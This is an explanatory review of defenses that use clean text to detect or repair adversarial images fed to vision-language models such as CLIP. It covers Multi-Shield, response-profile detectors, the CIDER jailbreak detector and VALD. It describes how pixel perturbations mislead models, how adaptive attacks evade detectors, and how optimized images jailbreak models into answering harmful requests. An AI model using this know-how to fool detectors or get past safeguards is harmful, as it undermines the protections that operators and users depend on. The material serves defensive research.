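# Defenses that use clean text to detect or repair adversarial images

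## How can words help to catch or repair a tampered image?

An adversarial image is a picture with small, deliberate pixel changes, usually invisible to people, that make a model give a wrong output. Researchers demonstrated the effect on neural networks around 2013 and have since proposed many defenses, most of which examine only the picture. A newer group also uses text, such as a list of class names or a caption. These defenses grew out of vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together to caption pictures, answer questions about them or classify them. If an attacker has altered the picture but not the words, a defense may be able to use the words to detect the tampering, or even to recover the right answer.

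### What the attacker can change

Defenders have to assume some limit on the attacker, since anyone free to repaint the whole picture could turn a cat into a dog. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 4. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but find them useful because they are precise and because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

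Within the budget, the attack is an optimization problem. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximize L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where x is the original picture, y its true class, ε the budget and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. With access to the model's internals, the attacker can compute for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent, takes a small step in that direction, trims whatever exceeds the budget, and repeats.

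The attack needs to change an image only very slightly. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, report results for CLIP, the pair of image and text encoders that most text-based defenses rely on. Ten steps of the attack with a budget of 1/255 cut CLIP's accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0% on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, and from 85.7% to 14.7% on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects.

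These defenses assume that the attacker can change the image but not the text, which will not always hold. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines attacks with separate limits on changes to the image and to the text, so an image-only attacker has a text limit of zero. When the attacker can also edit the text, a tiny edit can be enough. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) includes a caption in which one changed character turns "bear" into "beer". The image-only case is realistic where the image and text reach the model by different routes, for example when a stranger uploads a photo to a service that keeps its own list of categories.

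### How CLIP compares a picture with words

CLIP's two encoders each turn their input into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Its developers trained them together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Training raised the similarity between each image and its own text and lowered the similarity between that image and the other texts in the same batch. The measure is cosine similarity,

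cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Their lengths play no part.

CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes without any training on those classes. Each class has a written prompt, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. The wording of the prompt matters slightly, so *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) averages the embeddings of 80 prompt templates for each class.

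Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show an attack. Suppose the prompt for "cat" has the embedding (1, 0), the prompt for "dog" has (0, 1), and a picture of a cat has (0.8, 0.6). All three have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The picture scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 with "cat" and 0.6 with "dog", so CLIP labels it "cat". If an attacker changes some pixels and moves the picture's embedding to (0.6, 0.8), the scores swap and CLIP labels it "dog".

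The attacked picture is still very close to the original, with a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The attacker only had to move the embedding across the diagonal that separates the two prompts. The model's confidence doesn't reveal the attack either. CLIP divides its similarities by a temperature before converting them into probabilities, and *ATAC* (2025) gives 0.01 as the typical value. Dividing by 0.01 turns a lead of 0.2 into 20, which puts the probability of "dog" above 99.99%.

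The attack does not change the two prompts, so they make an attractive reference. But every comparison also uses the image embedding, which the attacker controls, so the score is corrupted even though the prompts are clean. Text-based defenses therefore need something else, such as a second model that the attack did not target.

### Where the text comes from

How far a defender can trust the words depends on who wrote them and whether the writer was looking at the suspect picture.

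| Source of the text | Who controls it | Can an attack on the image corrupt it? | What it tells about this image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-name prompts | The defender | No | Nothing about which class is right |
| The user's question | The user | No | Sometimes a hint of the contents |
| A caption supplied by someone else | A photographer, publisher or uploader | No, but the attacker may have written it | Usually the main contents |
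| A derived caption | A model that reads the suspect image | Yes | That model's reading, right or wrong |

Class-name prompts are the safest and the least informative. The prompts for "cat" and "dog" are the same whichever animal the picture shows, and the defender doesn't know in advance which one is right. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, address this with Multi-Shield, a defense that compares the answer of an ordinary image classifier with the class that CLIP picks from the prompts, and refuses to answer if the two differ. They note that the method may struggle with labels such as "Class 1", which don't describe anything CLIP could match to an image.

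A defender can also write prompts about the condition of a picture instead of its contents. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses ten such prompts, including "An image with noise" and "An image with adversarial perturbations". Like prompts about contents, these are clean text and don't indicate which class is correct.

A question may carry more information about the image. "What breed is this dog?" presupposes a dog, unlike "What is in this picture?" Jiang and colleagues cite experiments in which image attacks badly damaged captioning and classification but only slightly damaged question answering. The questions may have supplied context that the attacker had not written. But a question may also leave a model fewer ways to go wrong, so this is weak evidence that questions protect against attacks.

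A caption supplied by someone else may be the best reference, because it can describe this particular picture without depending on its altered pixels. If a news agency captions a photo and a stranger later tampers with the image file, the caption is still clean. But an attacker who uploads both can write "a dog" under a picture of a cat that he has altered to be classified as a dog, and the defense will find no mismatch. Honest captions can also be vague or wrong, and a defense that relies on them will then raise false alarms.

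A derived caption looks like the previous kind, but a model wrote it from the suspect picture. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that uses captions written by the victim model, which is the model the attack is meant to fool. The caption may therefore describe what the attacker wanted the model to see. A false caption can still help with detection, since it may fit the picture badly, but it is a poor guide to what the picture shows. Using a different captioning model helps only if the attack doesn't fool that model too. Jiang and colleagues describe attacks that were computed on CLIP and BLIP, another vision-language model, and also worked against MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2.

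### Flagging an image or recovering the answer

A defense can detect an adversarial image, which means flagging it or refusing to answer, or repair it, which means getting the right answer despite the attack. One repair method is a counterattack, a second perturbation that the defender adds at test time. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) describes a counterattack that steers the image's embedding away from its possibly corrupted position. Another repair method is purification, which moves the image or its embedding back towards clean ones.

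In the two-class example, a repair has to move the embedding (0.6, 0.8) back across the diagonal to the "cat" side, while a detector only has to flag the image as tampered. Both are difficult because an untouched picture of a dog could have exactly the same embedding, and then the embedding and the two prompts would not be enough to tell the pictures apart.

Detection sounds like the easier job, and many researchers have treated it that way. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is smaller than it looks. Suppose a detector labels a clean picture x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the right label or refuses. Someone could use it to build a classifier that never refuses and that withstands changes of up to ε/2:

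- Take an altered picture within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
- If the detector refuses, search all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one until the detector accepts one, and use that label.

The search always succeeds because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Any other picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and within that distance the detector never accepts a picture under a wrong label.

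The search is far too slow to run in practice, so the theorem does not provide a working repair. It is more useful for checking whether a detector's reported results are plausible. A detector with 90% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, implies a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255, when the best known figure at the time was about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. The theorem also applies to detectors with fixed class prompts, since their output depends only on the image. If a caption is supplied with the image, the implied classifier would have it as input too, so high accuracy would be much less surprising.

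### What the scores measure

A detector usually gives each image a suspicion score and flags those beyond a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. A stricter threshold raises both. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting both rates, and at minimum the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. They re-tested one detector that caught 81% of adversarial images but flagged 28% of clean ones.

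The false positive rate matters a lot because most pictures are clean. If 100 of 100,000 uploaded pictures are adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% will catch 95 attacks and wrongly flag 4,995 clean pictures, so about 98% of its alarms will be false.

Some papers instead report the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds. This area equals the chance that a random adversarial image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. It is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator cannot tell from it how many attacks get through at a tolerable number of false alarms.

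The common measure for systems that give an answer is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the system handles correctly. Papers differ on what counts as correct. Villani and colleagues include refusals, because a system that refuses has avoided a mistake. With one undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, their Multi-Shield reaches a robust accuracy of 91.8%, but it also refuses 91.8% of the same attacked images, so it did not name the right class for any of them. That is a good result for detection, but it would score zero as repair. On clean images, where Villani and colleagues count refusals as errors, false alarms lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 92.7%.

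### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers by their knowledge of the defense. The first does not know that a detector exists and mounts a defense-unaware attack, computed against the undefended model. The second knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its exact parameters, and so develops the attack on its own copy of the detector. The third knows everything and optimizes against the model and detector at once. The second and third can mount adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the defense as well as the model.

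"White-box" often means only that the attacker knows the victim model, not necessarily the detector. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) lists knowledge of the detector separately. Krakover and colleagues, for example, test mostly white-box attacks, but these target the image classifiers and don't account for the CLIP-based detector.

Detectors can perform much worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade them, than against attacks made without knowledge of the defense. One detector that Carlini and Wagner studied runs a network many times with random parts switched off and flags pictures on which the answers vary. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks made without knowledge of the defense. Carlini and Wagner then optimized their pictures to fool many of these randomized networks together, and evaded the detector 98% of the time. The changes had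 to be about five times larger than before but remained invisible. The detector had still caught 60% of the pictures in an earlier adaptive attack, so a failed adaptive attack may only mean that the attacker chose the wrong objective.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that defenders should assume, at a minimum, that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can send it queries. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues go further and assume that the attacker knows the whole defense, apart from secrets that the defender can easily replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. Prompts like "a photo of a cat" hardly qualify as such secrets, since anyone could guess them. The same researchers call success against an attacker who is unaware of the defense an "absolute bare-minimum" that doesn't show whether the defense will withstand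 later attacks.

A detection rate or robust accuracy therefore means little without a description of the attacker. Multi-Shield scored 91.8% against an attacker who knew only the classifier. When Villani and colleagues let the attacker optimize against both the classifier and CLIP, Multi-Shield scored 20.4% at the same perturbation budget of 8/255.

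## Does the image match the class name it was given?

The simplest use of clean text is to check a classifier's answer. The classifier assigns a class to an image, and a second model tests whether the image fits that class's name better than the names of the other classes. If another name fits better, at least one of the two models is wrong, and the system can refuse to answer. Multi-Shield, the defense by Villani and colleagues, does this with CLIP as the second model.

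### How Multi-Shield decides

Multi-Shield works on top of an existing image classifier, which needs no retraining. It handles each picture x in five steps:

1. The image classifier scores every class and picks the highest. Call this class j.
2. Multi-Shield fills in a template for every class i to get a prompt Pᵢ, such as "Picture of a parrot" or "Picture of a dog".
3. CLIP turns the picture and the prompts into embeddings, and Multi-Shield computes h(x, Pᵢ), the cosine similarity between the picture and each prompt.
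4. Multi-Shield subtracts the score of the classifier's choice from the best score of all, which gives the rejection score R(x) = maxᵢ h(x, Pᵢ) − h(x, Pⱼ).
5. If R(x) is zero, Multi-Shield returns class j. If R(x) is above zero, it abstains.

The rejection score can't be negative, because no prompt scores higher than the best one. It is zero only when the classifier predicts the class CLIP scores highest. The example below uses invented scores for a photo of a parrot, before and after an attack on the classifier.

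| | Untouched photo | Attacked photo |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label | parrot | dog |
| CLIP score for "Picture of a parrot" | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| CLIP score for "Picture of a dog" | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CLIP score for "Picture of a ship" | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Rejection score | 0.29 − 0.29 = 0 | 0.27 − 0.23 = 0.04 |
| Result | "parrot" | no answer |

CLIP still ranks "parrot" first for the attacked photo, but Multi-Shield does not return that label. The disagreement between CLIP and the classifier shows that one of them is wrong but not which one, and in another case it could be CLIP.

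Any gap, whether 0.001 or 0.1, leads to a refusal. Having no threshold to tune is convenient, but an operator who gets too many false alarms has no obvious way to reduce them. Villani and colleagues suggest that the size of the gap could help decide what to do with a refused picture.

The method works because the attacker computed the pixel changes against the classifier. CLIP is a different network with different training, so the same changes often leave its ranking intact. But CLIP is not inherently harder to fool. When Villani and colleagues attacked the CLIP models directly, robust accuracy was 0%.

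### What Multi-Shield catches

Villani and colleagues tested Multi-Shield with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that needs no manual tuning, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the results below, the attack targeted only the image classifier. Two of the four classifiers had gone through adversarial training, meaning their training data included adversarial images.

| Image classifier | Robust accuracy alone | Robust accuracy with Multi-Shield | Attacked images refused | Clean accuracy, alone and with Multi-Shield |
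|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 94.8%, 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 65.6% | 88.4% | 23.4% | 93.7%, 91.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 10.3% | 88.7% | 78.7% | 70.9%, 63.8% |
| Oxford Pets, undefended | 1.1% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 93.1%, 89.6% |

Because refusals of attacked images count as successes here, subtracting them from the robust accuracy leaves the share of attacked images that received the right label. For the ImageNet classifier, this is 88.7 − 78.7 = 10.0%, slightly less than the 10.3% without Multi-Shield. Multi-Shield either returns the classifier's label or refuses, so it can turn wrong answers into refusals but can't add right ones. This is much more useful to a content-moderation service, which can pass refused images to a person, than to a car that has to recognise a road sign within a second.

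Clean accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7.1 points with the ImageNet classifier. One likely reason for the difference is that the CIFAR-10 experiments used a CLIP image encoder with extra training on CIFAR-10, so CLIP and the classifier disagreed less often. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, and Multi-Shield abstains even if CLIP picks a class that is only slightly different from the classifier's.

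The 7.1 points also understate the number of alarms, because they cover only clean pictures that the classifier labelled correctly and Multi-Shield then refused. Multi-Shield may also have refused some of the 29.1% of clean pictures that the classifier mislabelled. Those refusals prevent mistakes, but an operator looking for attacks would still have to deal with them.

Some attacked images got through because CLIP agreed with the classifier's wrong answer. With the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, this happened for 8.2% of the images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier in the table was wrong on 34.4% of attacked images, and CLIP agreed with about a third of its errors (11.6% of attacked images). Attacks that succeed against an adversarially trained classifier may also have to change features that CLIP relies on. Some images may also be ambiguous enough to mislead both models without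 any attack.

It is less clear how much the text itself contributes. Villani and colleagues compared Multi-Shield with Deep Neural Rejection, a detector that uses no text and checks the classifier's internal features at several layers. On the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, Deep Neural Rejection reached a robust accuracy of 96.1%, against 91.9% for Multi-Shield, with similar clean accuracy. So a defender doesn't need text to catch this kind of attack. On one of the adversarially trained classifiers, however, Multi-Shield scored 91.7% and Deep Neural Rejection 76.3%. Deep Neural Rejection also fell to 0% on the undefended classifier, well below Multi-Shield, when attackers knew the defense.

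A second ordinary image classifier could also be the comparison model, but it would need training on the classes, which CLIP's zero-shot classification avoids. The CIFAR-10 results don't fully show this advantage because the version of CLIP used there was trained on those classes.

### Prompts that are not possible answers

Multi-Shield cannot protect CLIP itself. If CLIP were the classifier and the defender checked its answer with the same model and prompts, the two answers would always match and the rejection score would always be zero. A defender can instead compare the picture with prompts that aren't candidate answers and look for an unusual pattern in the scores.

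Krakover and colleagues do this with their ten prompts about noise and tampering, although the victim models in their experiments are separate image classifiers. They first measure how similar 200 clean pictures are to each prompt. They then compute the first principal component of these similarities, which is the weighted combination of the ten scores that varies most among the clean pictures. A new picture's suspicion score is its value on that combination.

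On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes, the detector did well against attacks whose changes resemble random noise. Against AutoAttack, its area under the curve was 96.8% to 99.8%, depending on the classifier. It did worse against DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which search for very small changes, with an area under the curve of 63% to 86%. Krakover and colleagues found that the changes these two attacks make tend to follow the edges of objects, and so look less like noise.

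The prompt "A noisy image" hardly separated clean from attacked pictures for any attack, so Krakover and colleagues left it out, although they kept the very similar "An image with noise". This suggests that the detector doesn't rely on CLIP judging whether a description is true. The prompts serve as fixed reference points in the embedding space, and some happen to lie in a direction in which attacks push pictures. Krakover and colleagues picked the prompts by hand, based on how well they performed on validation images. The detector's parameters therefore come from clean pictures alone, but its design still depended on seeing which prompts worked.

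### A profile of responses to 70 prompts

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses general prompts about an image's contents instead of prompts about noise. Its 70 prompts fall into seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. They are separate from the class names that the victim model chooses between. The detector takes its measurements from the victim model itself, which is a CLIP-style model, so the attacker has full access to the encoder that the detector relies on.

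The detector computes each picture's cosine similarity with all 70 prompts and condenses the results into a profile of 43 numbers. Almost all of these numbers belong to four kinds of feature.

Thirty of the numbers are category statistics. Four are calculated for each of the seven categories: the average similarity, the spread, the highest value and the total of the positive values. The other two measure how evenly the image's similarity is distributed across the categories and how far the leading category is ahead of the next.

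Another eight numbers describe whether related prompts get similar scores. Vashagh and Razavi-Far link each prompt to the prompts with the closest text embeddings, which produces a fixed network, or graph. The main measure is

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)², summed over all linked pairs of prompts,

where sᵢ is the picture's similarity with prompt i and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. To take an invented example, suppose that "boat", "ship" and "harbour" are all linked with strength 1. An untouched photo scores 0.30, 0.28 and 0.27 with them, which gives E = 0.02² + 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.0014. An attacked photo scores 0.30, 0.19 and 0.21, which gives E = 0.11² + 0.09² + 0.02² = 0.0206. The highest score is 0.30 in both cases, but the second photo's scores are far less consistent. The other graph features record whether such inconsistencies are concentrated in a few prompts, and how much the scores change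 when the detector averages each one with its neighbours.

For each category, Vashagh and Razavi-Far use clean training images to estimate the usual similarities and how they vary together. The detector then calculates two numbers, which measure how far a new image is from the norm for each of its two strongest categories.

Two more numbers measure how much the picture's embedding and its 70 similarities change when the detector alters the picture slightly. The detector makes three altered copies, using changes such as a small shift, a mild blur or a contrast adjustment. The last of the 43 numbers is the length of the image embedding, which cosine similarity ignores.

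A small neural network with three hidden layers turns the profile into a suspicion score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train this network on clean and adversarial pictures and leave CLIP unchanged, whereas Multi-Shield needs no examples of attacks. The profile detector also doesn't use the class that the victim model chose, so it tests whether a picture's responses look normal rather than whether that class fits the picture.

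### How well the profile separates clean from attacked images

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10 (a set of photos in ten classes), with three CLIP-style models and five attacks. The attacks were projected gradient descent, a version of gradient descent with momentum, CW, AutoAttack and a "flow" attack, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. The perturbation budget, for attacks that had one, was about 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and about 8/255 on STL-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, they replaced the standard AutoAttack procedure with a simpler 20-step iterative attack, so those results are weaker evidence of how the detector handles strong attacks.

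When the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, the area under the curve ranged from 91.0% to 99.95%. A defender usually won't know which attack to expect, so Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained the detector only on projected gradient descent and tested it on the other four attacks. The area then ranged from 90.1% to 99.8%. This is a good result, especially for the flow attack, which alters images quite differently from projected gradient descent. None of these attacks was designed with the detector in mind. For attacks that were, the average area on CIFAR-10 was 79.3%.

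Vashagh and Razavi-Far report a true positive rate for only one combination, namely CIFAR-10, one CLIP model and projected gradient descent. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 92.85% of the adversarial images. They also repeated this test with fewer features:

| Features in the profile | True positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|
| Category statistics only | 74.10% |
| Category statistics and deviation from clean pictures | 76.45% |
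| Category statistics and prompt graph | 83.95% |
| Category statistics and stability | 88.25% |
| All features | 92.85% |

Stability adds the most, and it depends less on text than the other features do. One of its two numbers compares only image embeddings, so a defender could compute it without prompts. The pattern of responses to the prompts is informative, since category statistics alone catch almost three quarters of the attacks, but part of the detector's success comes from using shifted and blurred copies of the picture. These copies also slow the full detector, which takes about 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 13 without them and 6 for a simple check of the model's confidence.

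A 5% false positive rate would be too high for a service that receives mostly clean images. The true positive rate at 1% false positives, which Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, would better indicate whether the detector is practical.

### Why many scores may reveal more than one

An attack can easily make a single similarity score look normal, because attacks are often designed to raise the score of a wrong answer. In a comparison by Fares and colleagues, plain CLIP similarity between an image and the victim model's response scored only 0.51 to 0.62 as a detector, where guessing would score 0.5.

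The attacker has less reason to control the rest of the profile. An attack on CLIP's CIFAR-10 classification depends only on the picture's similarity to ten class prompts, while the embedding has hundreds of dimensions. The attack changes the embedding so that a wrong class scores highest, but its objective doesn't keep the scores for general prompts such as "food" or "plant" at values normal for an unattacked picture. General prompts therefore measure some of the directions that the attack leaves uncontrolled. The weak alterations may also help because the attacker tuned the changes to exact pixel positions and values, so a slight shift or blur may disrupt those changes more than it disrupts the picture's real contents.

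Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested a detector that uses only the probability of the winning class. On STL-10, its area under the curve ranged from 58.3% to 91.2%, while the profile detector never fell below 95.4%. But on Tiny-ImageNet, the simple detector did better in 6 of the 15 combinations of model and attack. One score can therefore be enough, but its performance varies too much for a defender to rely on it with new images or attacks.

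Apart from its stability features, the profile depends entirely on one image embedding, so extra prompts cannot expose an attack that reproduces the embedding of an untouched picture. The detector also learns what is normal from clean pictures in the same dataset on which Vashagh and Razavi-Far test it, so it might wrongly flag harmless photos from an unfamiliar camera or of unusual subjects. Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave such real-world shifts to future work.

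## Do the image, its caption and the user's question fit together?

Systems that write captions or answer questions have no fixed list of classes, so a defender can't do what Multi-Shield does and test an answer against all the alternatives. The defender has only the image, the user's question and whatever the model writes about the image. This leaves three possible comparisons: image with caption, image with question, and caption with question.

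### What a mismatch can show

Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a cat on a sofa, and a VLM captions it "a dog on a sofa". An encoder that the attack also affects may still score the wrong caption as a good match for the image. A poor match may also occur without an attack, because captioning models make mistakes on unaltered images. In MirrorCheck, Fares and colleagues avoid comparing text with an image by generating a new image from the caption and comparing it with the input image. No published defense appears to use a third party's caption instead of the VLM's.

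An honest user's question, by contrast, is clean text. If the user asks "What breed is this cat?" and the victim model's encoder places the altered image near "dog", the question and the image no longer match. But honest users also ask about things that are not in the picture. *Question Relevance in VQA* (2016) gives the example of asking "What is the woman wearing?" about a picture of a cat.

Mismatches between an image and a question can be common even without an attack. VizWiz contains photos that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that 28% of these questions are unanswerable. Some are probably unanswerable only because the photo is blurred or badly framed, but a detector that treated every unanswerable question as a sign of an attack would still reject more than a quarter of these honest requests.

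It is usually more helpful to tell the user what is missing. For the cat picture, *Question Relevance in VQA* suggests the reply "There is no woman." *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) treats conflicts between image and question as a cause of false answers, not as attacks, and includes a prompt that tells the model to check whether the image contains what the question mentions. A match doesn't prove that the image is safe either, because "What colour is the sofa?" fits the photo whether the model sees a cat or a dog.

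A defender can ask its own question to avoid the problem of mismatches that occur without an attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe PIP, a detector that asks the model an irrelevant question about every image. It then uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine which parts of the input influence the answer, to classify the image as clean or adversarial.

The caption and the question are both text, so a language model can compare their meanings instead of relying on a similarity score. It would easily detect that "What breed is this cat?" conflicts with "a dog on a sofa", but the conflict wouldn't show whether the user or the caption was wrong. *DefenSee* (2025) combines text extracted from the image with the user's prompt in a template that guides a language model step by step towards recognizing harmful requests. This should help when an attacker splits a harmful request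 between the image and the prompt, but it may help less when pixel changes have corrupted the extracted text.

### When close agreement is the warning

In the cat example, a mismatch is the warning sign, but for some attacks a match is. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. In an image jailbreak, the user is the attacker and submits a harmful question with an image optimized to make the model comply. The question is therefore not clean text, but it is still informative because the attacker wants it answered and so can't replace it with something unrelated.

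*Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIDER, a detector for adversarial images. It is based on the idea that the optimization transfers some of the question's harmful content into the image, so the image's embedding should be closer to the question's than a clean image's is. Xu, Qi and colleagues tested this with 40 harmful questions, five adversarial images and five ordinary photos, using the encoders of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM. For almost every question, the adversarial images were closer.

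The raw similarity is still a poor detector because it varies too much between questions. In an invented example, a clean photo has a similarity of 0.17 with one harmful question, and an adversarial image has a similarity of 0.15 with another. Any threshold low enough to flag the adversarial image would also flag the clean photo. Xu and colleagues therefore measure how the similarity changes after the image passes through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. If this lowers the clean photo's similarity from 0.17 to 0.165 and the adversarial image's from 0.15 to 0.10, the drops are 0.005 and 0.05, and a threshold of 0.02 separates them.

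CIDER handles each request in four steps:

1. It computes the embeddings of the question and the image, and their cosine similarity.
2. It runs 350 denoising iterations on the image and computes a new image embedding after every 50.
3. It subtracts each new similarity from the original one.
4. If any of these differences exceeds the threshold, it refuses the request. Otherwise it passes the question and the original image to the VLM.

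Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of clean images pass when paired with harmful questions. CIDER then detected 79.69% of 800 pairs that each combined an adversarial image with a question from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It detected 81.37% with questions from another collection, RedTeam-2k, and 93.87% with images from a different attack, ImgJP. None of these attacks was designed to evade CIDER.

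The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. On HarmBench, CIDER lowered it from 60% to 0% for LLaVA and from 57% to 9% for MiniGPT-4. The other two tests gave these results:

| Model | RedTeam-2k, without and with CIDER | ImgJP, without and with CIDER |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.9%, 1.9% | 61.0%, 3.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 24.1%, 4.4% | 4.0%, 1.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 43.8%, 15.6% | 52.5%, 4.0% |
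| Qwen-VL | 10.6%, 2.4% | 6.5%, 0.0% |

An attack can go undetected and still fail. CIDER missed about 20% of the HarmBench pairs, but none of those produced a harmful answer from LLaVA. With MiniGPT-4 on RedTeam-2k, however, CIDER missed 18.6% of the pairs and 15.6% of all pairs still succeeded, so about 84% of the missed attacks worked. Without CIDER, 44% of all attacks worked, so CIDER tended to miss the more dangerous images in that test.

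CIDER also makes the protected models less useful. Their performance on MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about images, fell by roughly 30%. Xu and colleagues suspect that refusals are the cause. They also tried a version that passes the denoised image to the model instead of refusing. This version hardly affected ordinary performance but protected the models much less.

Xu and colleagues' choice of threshold may explain some of these refusals. They set it so that 95% of clean photos pass when paired with harmful questions, which usually have nothing to do with the photo. An ordinary question is usually about the photo, so the similarity may start higher and fall further when the denoiser removes detail. The false positive rate on ordinary requests could then be well above 5%.

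CIDER also flags an image only when denoising makes it less similar to the question. If an honest user asks "What breed is this cat?" about the photo altered to look like a dog, successful denoising should make the image more similar to the question, so CIDER would miss the attack. Detecting both kinds of attack would require checking for increases in similarity as well as drops, which would probably cause more false alarms.

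### Comparing captions of altered copies

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) deals with attacks like the one on the cat photo, which lead to harmless but wrong answers. It makes slightly altered copies of the suspect image and checks whether the model describes them all in the same way, without using the user's question as a reference. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's stability features rest on the same idea, but VALD also uses the altered copies to help repair the answer.

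VALD's first stage takes little compute and uses no text. It makes ten copies of the image using large crops, blur, JPEG compression and masking of random pixels. The victim model's image encoder processes them together, and VALD computes the average similarity between the copies and the original. If the average is high enough, VALD treats the image as clean and the model answers as usual. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold on clean images so that about 95% of them pass this stage.

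For the remaining images, the model writes a caption for the original and for each copy, and a small text encoder turns the captions into embeddings. VALD uses these to measure how similar each caption is to every other, then scales each caption's values so that they add up to 1. Two captions with the same meaning should have nearly the same pattern of similarities. VALD measures the difference between each pair of patterns with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical patterns and grows as they differ. If no difference exceeds a second threshold, VALD keeps the original caption. Another 0.5% to 1% of clean images pass at this step.

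If the captions disagree too much, VALD gives them to a larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, which doesn't receive the image. The prompt includes a warning that the original may be adversarial and an instruction to keep details that appear in most captions and drop those that appear in only a few. In one example, the caption of the attacked image described a coconut beauty product, while the captions of the copies mostly described a wooden bench in a snowy park. One also mentioned a bird on the bench. The final caption kept the bench, trees and snow, and left out the bird and the beauty product.

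Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD on 1,000 photos from MS-COCO, a dataset with human-written captions, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Two of the three attacks, MF-ii and MixAttack, use the victim model's own image encoder. The third, M-Attack, doesn't need access to the victim model and includes cropping in its optimization. The caption scores below measure how similar the model's caption is to a human one, not the percentage of captions that are correct. Ranges cover the three attacks.

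| Model | Clean images, no defense | Attacked images, no defense | Attacked images, VALD | Clean images recognized as clean | Attacked images detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.722 | 0.268–0.440 | 0.673–0.716 | 96.0% | 99.1–99.8% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.703 | 0.217–0.305 | 0.655–0.709 | 95.4% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.723 | 0.484–0.565 | 0.689–0.711 | 93.0% | 91.2–98.7% |

VALD restores most of the lost caption quality. The attacks do less damage to Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three models, but VALD also misses more of the attacks on it. Most of the missed attacks seem to have had little effect. VALD missed 8.8% of the MixAttack images, but running the full defense on every image raised the score only from 0.704 to 0.705.

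Some of the improvement is unrelated to attacks. When Kadvil and colleagues ran the full defense on clean images, LLaVA's score still rose from 0.722 to 0.733, presumably because combining several captions removes ordinary mistakes. The repaired captions should therefore be compared with 0.733 rather than 0.722, which makes the remaining damage slightly larger.

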